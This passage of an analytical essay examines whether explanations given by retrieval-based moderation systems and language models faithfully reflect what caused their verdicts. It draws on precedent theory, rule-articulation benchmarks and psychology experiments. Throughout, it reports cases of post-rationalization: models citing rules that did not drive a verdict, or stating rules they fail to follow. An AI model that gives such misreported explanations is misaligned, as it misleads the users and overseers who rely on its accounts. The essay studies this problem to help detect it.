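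A swap test on this vote needs no repeated runs. If a moderator relabels case C as high risk, high risk wins by two votes to one, so the verdict depended on C's label. It depended on D's label in the same way, but not on B's or E's. CaseLaw's operator can recount the vote with any labels and get an exact answer for each post, whereas for the forum's language model, arithmetic could only give a minimum for the share of removals that depended on the labels.

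The thresholds matter as much as the labels. If B's threshold were 0.88 instead of 0.90, B would vote and the result would be a tie. High risk would win the tie because its voting cases would have an average similarity of 0.895, compared with 0.85 for the safe ones. A full explanation of why this post stayed up would therefore have to include B's threshold, even though B didn't vote, and that threshold was set because of how it affected other posts.

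If 16 cases vote 12 to 4, relabeling any one of them would leave the verdict unchanged, even though together they determined it. An accurate explanation would report the tally, because it would be wrong to name any one case as the cause or to conclude that none of them mattered.

### A rule that the system never received

The researchers collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They used 40,000 of the posts as CaseLaw's library, 5,000 to set the thresholds and the remaining 5,000 to test it. They also simulated a policy change by adding exemptions, such as one for factual posts about a single person that don't generalize to a whole gender. This changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts. To adapt CaseLaw, they relabeled the affected cases in its library and left its models unchanged. The table gives average precision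 and recall across the four risk levels.

| System | Precision and recall, original policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |
| Language model with the written policy and no examples | 49.8%, 49.8% | 45.9%, 46.1% |

CaseLaw's scores barely fell after the policy change, partly because its updated library contained the new answers for thousands of posts similar to those in the test. No part of CaseLaw received the text of the exemptions or any note of which posts qualified. Its verdicts were still mostly consistent with the exemptions because the moderators' labels were consistent with them.

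Each stored case also has a written rationale for its label, which the researchers keep for audits. The rationales play no part in the vote, so replacing all 40,000 with unrelated text would not change a single verdict. Suppose case C's rationale is that its post discusses only one person. If CaseLaw's operator sent that rationale to the new post's author as the reason the post stayed up, the notice would misreport the decision by design, and no experiment would be needed to establish this.

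The rationale explains why a moderator labeled C safe, and C's label affected the verdict. These facts support the explanation "Your post resembles two posts that moderators judged safe, one of them because it discussed only one person." They don't support "Your post is safe because it discusses only one person," since nothing in CaseLaw checked whether the new post does.

For some precedents, even the longer explanation could be false. CaseLaw's operators log cases from live moderation, and a batch can enter the library if people check a sample and find at least 95% of its labels right. A precedent may therefore be an earlier CaseLaw verdict that no moderator has reviewed.

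The mix of cases in the library also affects verdicts. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, CaseLaw's average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. Common labels can win votes just because the library holds more cases with those labels. Near-duplicates lowered the score to 69.5% when they made up three quarters of the library, since copies of one wrong decision can outvote the other cases. A user who saw the voting cases would not learn that some of them won because the library held so many like them.

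### When a language model decides after retrieval

Class-RAG, an older design from Meta, retrieves cases in much the same way but leaves the decision to a language model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built it to screen requests to generative AI systems. It finds the two most similar safe requests and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a label and a short explanation, and passes them to a small Llama model trained for the task.

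During training, the model learned to give its answer first, then cite the examples it had used, then explain. A larger Llama model had written those citations and explanations after being told the correct answer. This is post-rationalization, or finding a reason to fit an answer already settled on. The training text therefore recorded which examples the larger model chose to support a known answer, not what caused an answer.

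In use, Class-RAG outputs only its first word, and its operators read off the probability of "unsafe." Omitting the citation and explanation saves time and avoids giving users an explanation that the model learned to write after giving its verdict.

To see whether the model followed its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The verdict changed for 99.49% of safe requests but only 12.29% of unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama's safety training, in which it had already learned to recognize harmful content. But with the reversed library, Class-RAG flagged 93% of requests, so the model may partly have been defaulting to "unsafe" when the examples made no sense. Removing the explanations may also have contributed.

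Chen and colleagues argue that retrieved examples make the decisions interpretable. But for most unsafe requests, reversing the examples' labels did not change the verdict, so "flagged because it resembles these two unsafe requests" would have been a doubtful explanation. In CaseLaw with only two labels, by contrast, reversing every label would reverse every vote and therefore the verdict. When a language model makes the decision, a list of the retrieved cases shows what the model received but not what it used. Finding that out requires separate methods, which a later section covers.

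The same limit applies to systems that retrieve rules. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate-speech classifier that retrieves passages of a policy instead of past cases, and counts those passages as built-in explanations. The passages may well justify the verdict, but retrieving them doesn't show that they influenced it.

### Precedents that bind and precedents that only inform

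Some designs let the decision-maker choose which precedents apply. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, retrieved 15 similar past cases for each new one and had a person or a language model mark each as a precedent or as not applicable. The cases marked as precedents then determined the verdict.

They compared this method with decisions based on written guidelines, using five groups. Three were Reddit communities that keep or remove comments. The other two groups rated how toxic posts were. Members of one had been targets of toxic posts, while members of the other had only seen them. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the group's own decision. In four of the five groups, precedents raised the accuracy of human participants by 16 to 23 percentage points and that of language models by 21 to 33. Neither gain was statistically significant in the fifth, AmItheAsshole, a Reddit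 community where people ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of ambiguous comments left less for precedents to clarify.

After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdicts and were free to ignore the cases they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. People must therefore have departed from their chosen precedents at least some of the time. Anyone who justified such a verdict by listing the precedents would have been sincere but wrong about what caused it. Under the binding procedure, citing the precedents is accurate because they determine the verdict.

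Even when precedents are binding, a language model that selects them can choose the ones that support the verdict it already leans toward. Chen and Zhang's prompt showed the model each past case with its outcome, so a model that leaned toward removing a comment could accept the removals as precedents and reject the rest. An operator could reduce this risk by hiding the outcomes until the model has chosen. CaseLaw doesn't have this problem, because it fixes its thresholds before the new post arrives.

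### Older programs that reasoned from cases

Programs that decide by past cases are much older than language models. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) described a four-step cycle that became a standard account of the field. A program retrieves similar cases, reuses their solutions, revises the result if it fails, and retains the new case. CaseLaw fits this cycle closely. It uses NoteCap's records to retrieve cases and reuses their labels by counting them. Moderators revise the labels in the audits and retain the batches that pass.

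Aamodt and Plaza's typical case-based program did more at the reuse step than CaseLaw does, because it adapted the old solution to the differences between the cases. They treat methods that only assign the label of the most similar case as a variant, in which adaptation is "outside the scope." Some older programs also explained why two cases matched. PROTOS, for example, matched cases using a network of general knowledge about its subject, and asked the user to explain any feature that it lacked. This took a lot of hand-built knowledge, which is one reason designs based on numerical similarity are attractive.

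Aamodt and Plaza describe HYPO, a legal program that used precedents to produce and assess arguments for both sides of a dispute. Vincent Aleven's CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases, focused on distinctions, the relevant differences between a precedent and the new case. Suppose a company won a trade-secrets case in which a rival had bribed one of its employees, and in the new case nobody paid a bribe. The rival will emphasize that difference, but the company can play it down if the rival lied to get the secret, because bribery and lying both support the broader conclusion that the rival used improper means.

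CaseLaw also sets some precedents aside, as it did with B and E, but it does so based only on a number. A user who thinks C should have been set aside too has no argument to respond to. A CATO-style explanation would describe what the two posts have in common, how they differ and why the difference doesn't matter, and the user could dispute each point.

People seem to like explanations that cite cases. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a program that predicted blood-alcohol levels from similar past cases. Readers rated explanations that showed a similar case significantly higher than ones that stated a rule. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, so operators can't use them to decide which kind is faithful.

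### How a rule can report what a precedent contributed

Legal theory offers a good argument that citing a rule for a verdict that depended on precedents can be accurate, though it has looked like an error so far. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) presents John Horty's reason model, which describes a case as a set of factors that each favor one side. A decided case also has an outcome and a reason, which is the set of factors on the winning side that the court relied on. By deciding the case, the court ranks its reason above any reason the losing side could offer on those facts. Later courts may decide freely as long as they don't contradict earlier rankings.

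Mullins gives the example of an airline that refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favors the passenger, but it was a safety or hygiene risk, which favors the airline. The court ruled for the airline because of the risk. That decision establishes the ranking

{restrained} < {risk}.

Another passenger then wants to bring a dog that is restrained, poses a risk and is an assistance animal. The court can't rule for this passenger because the dog is restrained, since the crocodile case ranked that below the risk. But it may rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor that was absent from the crocodile case. If it does, it adds the ranking

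{risk} < {assistance animal}.

Suppose a third passenger has an assistance dog that poses the same risk but isn't restrained, and no other factor favors the airline. Under the reason model, the passenger must win, because the court in the previous case relied only on the dog being an assistance animal and ranked that above the risk. Under the rival result model, only the facts and outcome of a precedent count, and it binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. An unrestrained dog makes the passenger's case weaker than a restrained one would, so the airline may win. The two models differ here only because the court's stated reason is binding under the reason model.

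This defends explanations that cite a rule and no precedent. If a precedent contributes a ranking, an explanation can report that contribution by stating the ranking. The third passenger can learn what the earlier case added to the law from the sentence "An assistance animal may fly even if it poses some risk." Naming the earlier case would help with an appeal, but omitting it wouldn't make the explanation false. The forum's moderators could likewise write, "Jokes about a member's competence are personal attacks, even when they concern how the member did a job." That would report what the three old removals contributed, if the model used them to interpret the rule.

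The defense covers an explanation only if it states the reading of the rule derived from the precedents and the verdict follows from that reading. "The post attacks another member personally, which the rule forbids" does not qualify, because it applies the original rule and leaves out the ranking that the precedents added.

Legal theorists disagree about whether such a ranking amounts to a rule. In *Do precedents create rules?*, Grant Lamond argues that precedents create a special type of reason, because courts often distinguish earlier cases in ways that are hard to reconcile with rules. On this view, later courts must treat the earlier decision as correct, so an accurate explanation would refer to that decision. The disagreement may affect how verdicts are described more than the verdicts themselves. Horty has shown that a rule-based account, with suitable limits on how later courts may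 narrow the rules, permits the same decisions as his reason model, so nobody could tell from a model's verdicts alone whether it was applying a rule or a ranking of reasons.

Mullins raises a more awkward problem for the defense, which is that courts sometimes avoid a precedent by rewriting its reason. A court facing the unrestrained dog could declare that the earlier passenger won because their dog was an assistance animal and was restrained. Mullins proves that if courts can do this without limit, the reason model reduces to the result model, and the stated reason has no force of its own. Mullins responds that such rewriting is a limited way of overruling a precedent and should face further restrictions. CaseLaw has no such restrictions. Only the labels and similarities of its cases affect its verdict, so its stored rationales have no more force than a court's reasons would under the result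 model.

### The defense and wrong labels

The hot-water refund tests this defense. Suppose the precedent about guests who emptied the tank themselves is mislabeled APPROVE. Under that label, the loss of hot water outweighs the guests' own fault. The new guest's request is at least as strong as theirs, so the precedent requires approval.

A wrong label can therefore support a verdict by valid steps, but only through a ranking that the policy rejects. An accurate explanation would have to say something like "lost hot water justifies a refund even when the guests used it all up," which anyone could check against the policy and find wrong. When DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash approved the refund, it cited criterion 3, which contains no such ranking. If the label decided the verdict, the citation left out the one step that a reader would have rejected.

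The defense can fail for a different reason when the labels are correct. Yao and colleagues found that correct DENY labels on weak cases lowered approvals, even though refusing a late complaint implies nothing about a prompt one. The precedents supply no ranking that leads to this result, so citing a rule can't be a way of reporting what they contributed.

Wrong labels also cause trouble in a library that contains correct ones. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with three trade-secrets cases. The first was decided for the plaintiff. The second was stronger for the plaintiff but decided for the defendant. The third has to go to the plaintiff because of the first case and to the defendant because of the second. With one mislabeled case in the library, a system could cite a precedent for whichever verdict it reached, and each citation would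 look sound on its own.

An operator could use such contradictions to find bad records. If the library lists the factors in each case, a simple program can search for pairs in which the stronger case lost and the weaker one won, and a moderator can check both. CaseLaw's records don't list factors for and against each label, so it can't run this check and would count a wrong label in its vote like any other. In the five-case example, a clerical error on case C would reverse the verdict even though no rule had changed.

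Another experiment could show whether a language model applies a ranking or copies a label. The experimenter would replace each precedent with one that looks quite different but establishes the same ranking, such as a case in which guests broke the oven themselves and got a refund. A model that applies the ranking should reach the same verdict as before, but if the model copies labels from similar cases, the new precedents should have little effect. Yao and colleagues found that precedents written for other requests had little effect, but those precedents also concerned other disputes, so the result fits both explanations.

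### Resemblances that a reader cannot see

If rule citations are unreliable, an operator might cite the cases instead. In CaseLaw, that would correctly report which cases voted, but not why the system treated them as similar to the new one. Aamodt and Plaza raise this issue in their example of a physician who is reminded of an earlier patient and reuses the diagnosis. They assume that important symptoms prompted the reminder, and not something like the patient's hair color. Someone who learned only the earlier patient's name could not tell whether the physician had relied on symptoms or hair color.

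ProtoPNet is an image classifier that identifies, for example, a bird's species by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training pictures. It displays the matching parts as its explanation, so a reader who sees two beaks side by side assumes that their shape decided the classification. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that small, deliberately designed changes to a picture could produce matches that made no sense to people. Artifacts from ordinary JPEG compression could also mislead the network. The matches did determine the classification, but the network measured similarity differently from how people see it.

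CaseLaw has a comparable gap. A user would see two posts, but the system compared NoteCap's records of them after another program had turned those records into numbers. In a test on 2,000 posts, precision for unsafe posts was 67.4% with the raw text, 74.0% with a summary and 87.7% with NoteCap's records. When general-purpose language models produced the records instead, the five most similar cases changed between repeated runs for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. With NoteCap the top five stayed the same, which makes CaseLaw's choice of cases repeatable but no easier to understand.

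Showing users NoteCap's records would help, since a user could object that a post filed as a complaint was a joke. The numerical comparison would still be opaque, but an operator can test it by editing the post one detail at a time and recalculating its similarity to each voting case. If changing only the name of the city drops the similarity below a case's threshold, the match depended on the city.

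## Models that learn a rule from examples and then state it

In most of the earlier experiments, the model could cite a written policy or a list of rules whether or not it had used them. Without these, a model has to work out from labeled examples what separates one group of cases from another. Researchers can then ask the model what rule it used and check whether that rule predicts how it labels new cases.

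### A test of stated rules

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a test built from 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'." A program generates strings of five words or numbers and labels each True if it satisfies the rule and False otherwise. The model gets 64 labeled strings and has to label another. In a separate task, it gets labeled strings and has to state the rule.

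Researchers can learn little from a stated rule unless the model's labels follow a known rule, so Sherburn and colleagues check the labels first. High accuracy on ordinary strings isn't enough to identify the rule. If every string is in lowercase, nobody can tell whether a rule about the word "dog" also covers "DOG." They therefore alter some strings, for example by changing the case, replacing "cat" with "gato" or moving a word. Half of the 64 examples contain such alterations, but never the kind in the test string.

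GPT-4 marked the free-form answers by comparing them with the real rule, and its marks agreed with human marks about 95% of the time in a check. Sherburn and colleagues also read hundreds of the answers. They would have accepted a different rule if it had described the model's labels on a wide range of strings, but they found no such answer.

The table shows accuracy on the three kinds of rule that each model classified best. Curie is a smaller model in the GPT-3 family.

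| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labeled strings almost as well as GPT-4, but it could rarely state the rule and did no better than chance when choosing between two rules.

In case GPT-3 hadn't learned the rules well enough to state them, Sherburn and colleagues trained it further on labeled strings until it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for ten kinds of rule. Asked to state those rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. They then trained it on 500 correct explanations of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never stated seven of the ten correctly, and it succeeded on the others 5%, 15% and 40% of the time.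 It often named the right word but got the rule wrong. When the rule was that the string ends with "sharp," for example, it wrote that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun.

Sherburn and colleagues suggest that training on labels may have added little more than a final step that turns the model's internal activity into True or False, and that the model couldn't describe this step. They didn't test this idea.

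GPT-4's success is harder to interpret than GPT-3's failure. The examples are in the prompt when GPT-4 states the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them without any access to how it labels strings. Sherburn and colleagues therefore consider a correct statement necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Removing the examples from the prompt rules out that possibility. *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals* reports that models trained on examples of a policy, such as preferring risky options, could describe the policy with no examples in the prompt. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports that models trained on tasks such as chess puzzles and table lookups generally couldn't explain what they did. A commenter on the post objected that it covered only two fairly small models without reasoning training. A preference for risk is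 also easier to describe than a lookup procedure, so the two results don't conflict.

### Wrong rules that predict the model's labels

A model can state the wrong rule and still describe its own behavior correctly. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested for this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* by comparing GPT-4's stated rules with both its own labels and the real rules. They gave GPT-4 sets of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, with each object labeled True or False according to a hidden rule. For each new set, GPT-4 stated a rule and then labeled the objects. They turned the stated rules into code and ran it on the same objects.

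For 34 rules built from operators such as "and," "or" and "not," GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3% of the time. But its final stated rule was equivalent to the hidden rule in only 15 of the 34 cases (44.1%). When the hidden rule was "circle and blue," for instance, GPT-4's stated rule was "large and blue," which fitted 85% of the labels it had been given. That stated rule was wrong, but it may accurately describe how GPT-4 was labeling objects.

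Two mostly correct sets of answers would agree often even if they had nothing to do with each other, so harder rules give a better test. In 78 other rules, an object's label depended on the rest of its set, as in "same color as another object." GPT-4's final statement was never equivalent to the real rule. Its later labels were right only 69% of the time, and in a sample of these rules its statements fitted 77% of the labels it had already seen. If the errors in the labels and the statements had been unrelated, the two would have agreed about

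0.69 × 0.77 + 0.31 × 0.23 = 0.60,

or 60% of the time. They actually agreed 95.5% of the time, so GPT-4's labels were usually wrong in the way its stated rule predicted.

Loo and colleagues conclude that the statements and the labels probably come from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 stated each rule before labeling, so it may simply have applied the sentence it had just written. Having to state a rule also lowered its accuracy on later objects from 98.7% to 93.4% for the simpler rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show what rule GPT-4 follows when it isn't asked to state one.

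In the preliminary experiments in *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model labeled an object and then stated the rule. When the experimenters swapped the label in between, for example from False to True, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. But it also changed about 80% of the time when the model got a different object that called for the same label, so much of the 90% may reflect unstable statements rather than post-rationalization.

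A model may state a rule and then fail to follow it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked models that can read images how much of an object must be a certain color for the object to count as that color, and then had them judge pictures. The models drew this rule from general knowledge, not from labeled examples. They followed it almost perfectly when the color covered none or all of the object, and least well when it covered between 20% and 50%. They often applied the color word at coverage far below their stated threshold. In many cases, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coverage and then contradicted its rule.

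### Newer models

Newer models still have trouble stating harder rules. *RuleForge* (2026) tested models on rules they had to infer from images. On new combinations of rules, GPT-6 Sol picked the right rule from a list 84.1% of the time but explained it correctly only 5.3% of the time. A smaller model trained on such rules was worse at picking the right one (66.0%) but better at explaining it (16.5%). Recognizing a rule in a list is easier than producing it. This matters for any system that asks a model to select the violated rule, as Mazzoni and Failla did with Jev.

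In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models act on a hidden rule as well as state it. A model reads accounts of earlier warriors who each defeated a castle's guardian, then must work out which weapon or steps a new guardian requires. For example, the guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and the guardian's role might determine its color. The benchmark separately scores how efficiently the model succeeds and how well it describes the rule. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

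Across 48 combinations of model and task, the two scores correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.85 for seven human participants. People who missed the rule generally did poorly, but some models, most clearly Gemini, succeeded fairly often even though their descriptions of the rule were almost entirely wrong.

In one task, the models probably succeeded by copying. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best when they had too few accounts to determine the rule, and did worse as they got more. With few accounts, there are few weapons to choose from, so copying one that an earlier warrior used is more likely to work. The models' success rose and fell with the success rate of this kind of copying. If a model copied a weapon that happened to work and then stated a rule, it would misreport how it chose the weapon, even if the rule was right.

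### Deciding by rule or by resemblance

A model can also classify new cases without a rule, by comparing all their features with those of the examples. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalization, whereas rule-based generalization uses only the few features needed to separate the groups. The two methods often give the same answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test called partial exposure that tells them apart.

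Suppose that the neighborhood forum has no written rule, and a model sees these three invented past decisions:

| Post | Contains an insult | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Treasurer | REMOVE |
| Second | Yes | Newsletter | REMOVE |
| Third | No | Newsletter | KEEP |
| New | No | Treasurer | ? |

The simplest rule that fits is to remove posts that contain insults, and it predicts KEEP for the new post. The second post shows that the subject doesn't determine the label. The new post shares its subject with the first post, its lack of an insult with the third, and nothing with the second. These resemblances are equal, so a model that goes by resemblance would answer REMOVE about half the time over many such posts. If the new post also repeated a phrase from the first one, resemblance would favor REMOVE, while the rule would still predict KEEP.

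When asked to explain a decision, either model could generate the statement that it removes insults. For the model that decides by resemblance, this would be false even when the model had kept the post. An accurate explanation would have to identify the third post and what the new post had in common with it.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran this test on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022). Small networks that learned the examples during training always followed the rule. When the examples were instead in the input, as precedents are, the networks relied entirely on resemblance and split their answers evenly between the two labels.

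Chan and colleagues found that a large language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, partly followed a rule. They gave it examples that combined a color and a shape, with nonsense words as labels. Because the model already preferred to go by color, they measured how much more it relied on a feature when that feature alone determined the label, and its reliance did increase. Smaller models showed less of this effect, and one with a billion parameters went almost entirely by resemblance. They also got a small network to follow rules in its input by training it on sequences that required this. How much these networks rely on resemblance therefore varies with the model and its training, so these results can't tell us how much a current model relies on it.

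Models in 2024 still did better on new cases that resembled the examples. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed models how a hidden rule changed several lists of numbers. One rule replaced the first two numbers with the sum of the last two, so [3, 4, 7] became [11, 11, 7]. In one version of the task, Claude 3.5 transformed new lists correctly 79% of the time but stated the rule correctly only 44% of the time. Since both tasks used the same examples, it must have transformed at least 35% of the new lists correctly without being able to state the rule.

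This gap might exist only because guessing a list is easier than guessing a rule. Li and colleagues tested this by changing one of three examples so that it broke the rule. Claude's accuracy on new lists fell from 65% to 22%, so it was relying on the examples, not just guessing. They also found that models did better when an example was numerically close to the new list, which they call neighbor-based reasoning. Search programs pick precedents by this kind of closeness.

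### Separating the answer from the label

Researchers can also look for the rule inside the model. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that a model classifies by first inferring an answer and then converting it into one of the label words in the examples. This would explain how a model can handle arbitrary labels, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

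Tao and colleagues tested the idea by copying internal activity from one run of a language model into another. The first prompt used the labels "true" and "false," and the model would have answered "true." The second used "cat" and "dog" with a different question, and the model would have answered "dog." The model processes text through a series of layers. At one layer, they copied the activity at the last position of the first prompt into the second run, then let that run continue. If the two steps are separate, the model should answer "cat," which combines the answer from the first run with the label words of the second.

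In Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model, copying at any of the first 17 layers had little effect, and the model still mostly answered "dog." Copying at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted "cat" in at least 70% of cases in nearly all settings. At later layers the answer shifted to "true," because the first run's output word was already determined by then. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, and in other tasks such as judging sentiment.

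So the model reaches an answer before it chooses a label, and the same inference step works with different label words. But Tao and colleagues used tasks that models largely know from training, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the examples mainly had to show which task was wanted and what the labels were. When examples have to settle what a vague rule means, the inference itself may depend on their labels.

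### One wrong example among eight

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models can't solve without examples. In one task, the model has to infer which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. If the symbol means addition, 2 and 3 give 5. They changed the result in a single example to fit another operation, such as multiplication, which gives 6.

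This change lowered the accuracy of four small models by 16 points on average, and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's wrong answer followed the operation in the altered example 81% of the time. The effect varied with the position of the altered example, although every example was equally informative.

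Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operation in the models' internal activity. With one wrong example in the prompt, they found signs of both operations in the early and middle layers. The models began to favor an answer only in the late layers. In one analysis, they asked the models for the operation instead of the numerical result. With correct examples, the right operation had a probability of 0.53 at the latest layer shown and the wrong one had zero. With one wrong example, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22.

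Detecting both operations doesn't prove that the model uses both, so Jiao and colleagues also disabled some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They targeted heads in the early and middle layers that attended too much to certain positions, and heads in the late layers that reduced support for the right operation when an example was wrong. Disabling a small number of these heads improved performance by more than 10%, which shows that they helped cause the errors.

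One mislabeled precedent among several correct ones could therefore leave a model with two competing readings of a rule. In principle, the model could decide by one reading and explain its decision by the other. But neither Jiao and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues had models write explanations, so their experiments don't show whether an explanation comes from the rule that produced the answer or whether the model constructs it afterward from the examples and the answer.

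### When several rules fit the examples

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so a model that states the wrong rule may have inferred it from the examples and reported it accurately. Without the second post in the forum example, "remove insults" and "remove posts about the treasurer" would fit equally well. A model that used the treasurer rule and stated it would be describing its own decision accurately, even though the forum follows a different rule.

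Test designers can reduce this ambiguity through their choice of examples. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the accounts always vary enough to recover the hidden rule. If every ranger were also a prophet, for instance, nobody could tell whether a large red weapon was due to the class or the role. Zheng and colleagues also varied the amount of evidence they gave two models. In several tasks, success rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then leveled off, which suggests the models were at least partly using the rule.

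Better examples can't exclude every alternative rule. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that seems to check for "lizard" could be checking for either "lizard" or a made-up word that never appears. Such ambiguity can explain why a model chooses the wrong rule among several that fit the examples, but it doesn't explain the wrong rules GPT-3 stated in the answers they reviewed. Every rule in those answers was either the expected one or inconsistent with the examples in the prompt.

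The objection is weakest when researchers compare the stated rule with the model's own labels, as Loo and colleagues did. The test is then whether the rule predicts those labels, particularly on cases where rival rules disagree. An operator could run a similar test with precedents by asking a model how it reads the policy, then writing new requests for which that reading and the closest precedent give different answers. If the model's verdicts follow the precedent, the model has misreported how it decides.

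This test only works if the stated rule is specific enough to predict a decision, because a reason that fits either verdict can't fail it. Loo and colleagues could turn "large and blue" into code, but no program could apply "minor inconvenience" to the hot-water refund.

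## People and judges who cite rules for their decisions

People also apply rules with earlier cases in mind, and psychologists have tested how those cases affect their decisions. Allen and Brooks published the best-known experiment in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991). Their participants had a rule that settled every case, so they didn't need to remember any examples.

### A sufficient rule and a misleading resemblance

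Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. In one version of the rule, an animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practiced on eight animals and then saw eight new ones. Each new animal differed from one of the practice animals only in whether it had spots.

Suppose a practice animal has six legs, a round body and no spots. It is a Digger because it has only one of the three Builder features. Its twin is identical except that it has spots, which make it a Builder, so its resemblance to the known Digger is misleading. Another practice animal has two legs, a round body and no spots. Its twin also has spots but is still a Digger, so the resemblance points to the right answer. Someone who used only the rule should do equally well on both twins. But Allen and Brooks found that people were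 slower or less accurate when the resemblance was misleading, as Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) recount in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*.

Thibaut and Gelaes suspected that the misleading animals were simply harder to classify. Changing the spots changes an animal's category only if its legs and body indicate different categories. Someone who checks the features in the rule's order must therefore check all three for a misleading animal but only two for a helpful one. The helpful animals also included those with all three features or none, which are easy to classify in any order.

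Thibaut and Gelaes moved spots to second place in the rule and left the rule in view throughout. Among 24 students, the effect disappeared once they excluded the easiest animals from the analysis. It returned in a second experiment, in which the new animals looked more like their practice twins, and it also appeared when they split the animals into separate parts. They concluded that an old example interferes with a rule only when the new item looks very similar to that example.

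DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash showed a similar pattern in Yao and colleagues' refund experiments. It was also given the written rule, and the labels had little effect unless the precedents were near-copies of the request.

### Slower answers and vague rules

In *Exemplar Similarity and Rule Application* (2010), Hahn and colleagues removed the conflict between the rule and an object's resemblance to earlier examples. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes the experiments. Participants learned that an object belonged to category A if it had a central cross, a curly top line and inverted triangles on its sides. They saw twelve examples three times each, then classified 96 new objects. Half of the new objects resembled the examples, but only in features that the rule didn't mention, so the resemblance gave no clue to the answer.

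People made errors on only 5% to 9% of the objects, but they were faster to correctly accept an object that fitted the rule if it resembled the examples. This difference in speed persisted even when the experimenters told them after every answer whether they were right.

Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce these results with a program that chose between applying the rule and recalling an example for each object. When it used only the rule, resemblance changed response times by just 5 milliseconds. When it used only examples, the difference was 199 milliseconds, but about half of its answers were wrong. A mixture of the two methods could match people's speed and errors without feedback. With feedback, the program learned to rely on the rule and the effect of resemblance shrank, whereas in people it remained strong.

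When people in these experiments accepted an object, "it had the three features" would usually have been an accurate explanation, because the examples affected how quickly people answered but rarely what they answered. Similarly, an experimenter who finds that a precedent affected a model's processing still has to show that the precedent changed the verdict.

Few rules outside the laboratory are this exact. Brooks and Hannah argue in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"* that the rules experts quote usually lack precise terms and a procedure for reaching a decision. They think such rules mainly direct attention to the features worth learning to recognize. In their five experiments, familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking features that fitted the rule equally well, even when people received the rule at the start. Brooks, Norman and Allen found in *Role of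 Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (1991) that doctors' diagnoses of skin disorders depended partly on whether they had already seen a similar-looking case.

A doctor who cites such a rule may sincerely name the right kind of feature but leave out the remembered patients who taught them what it looks like. The explanation is then incomplete rather than false, like one that cites only the neighborhood forum's ban on attacking members personally.

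### A war crimes appeal

These experiments measured answers and response times. Testing whether people misreport what moved them also requires their stated reasons, which judges routinely give.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supported. The legal question was whether such a conviction requires aid "specifically directed" at the crimes.

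The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant independently. Each judge received one earlier decision by the tribunal's appeals chamber, which held either that specific direction was unnecessary, supporting the conviction, or that it was necessary, supporting reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

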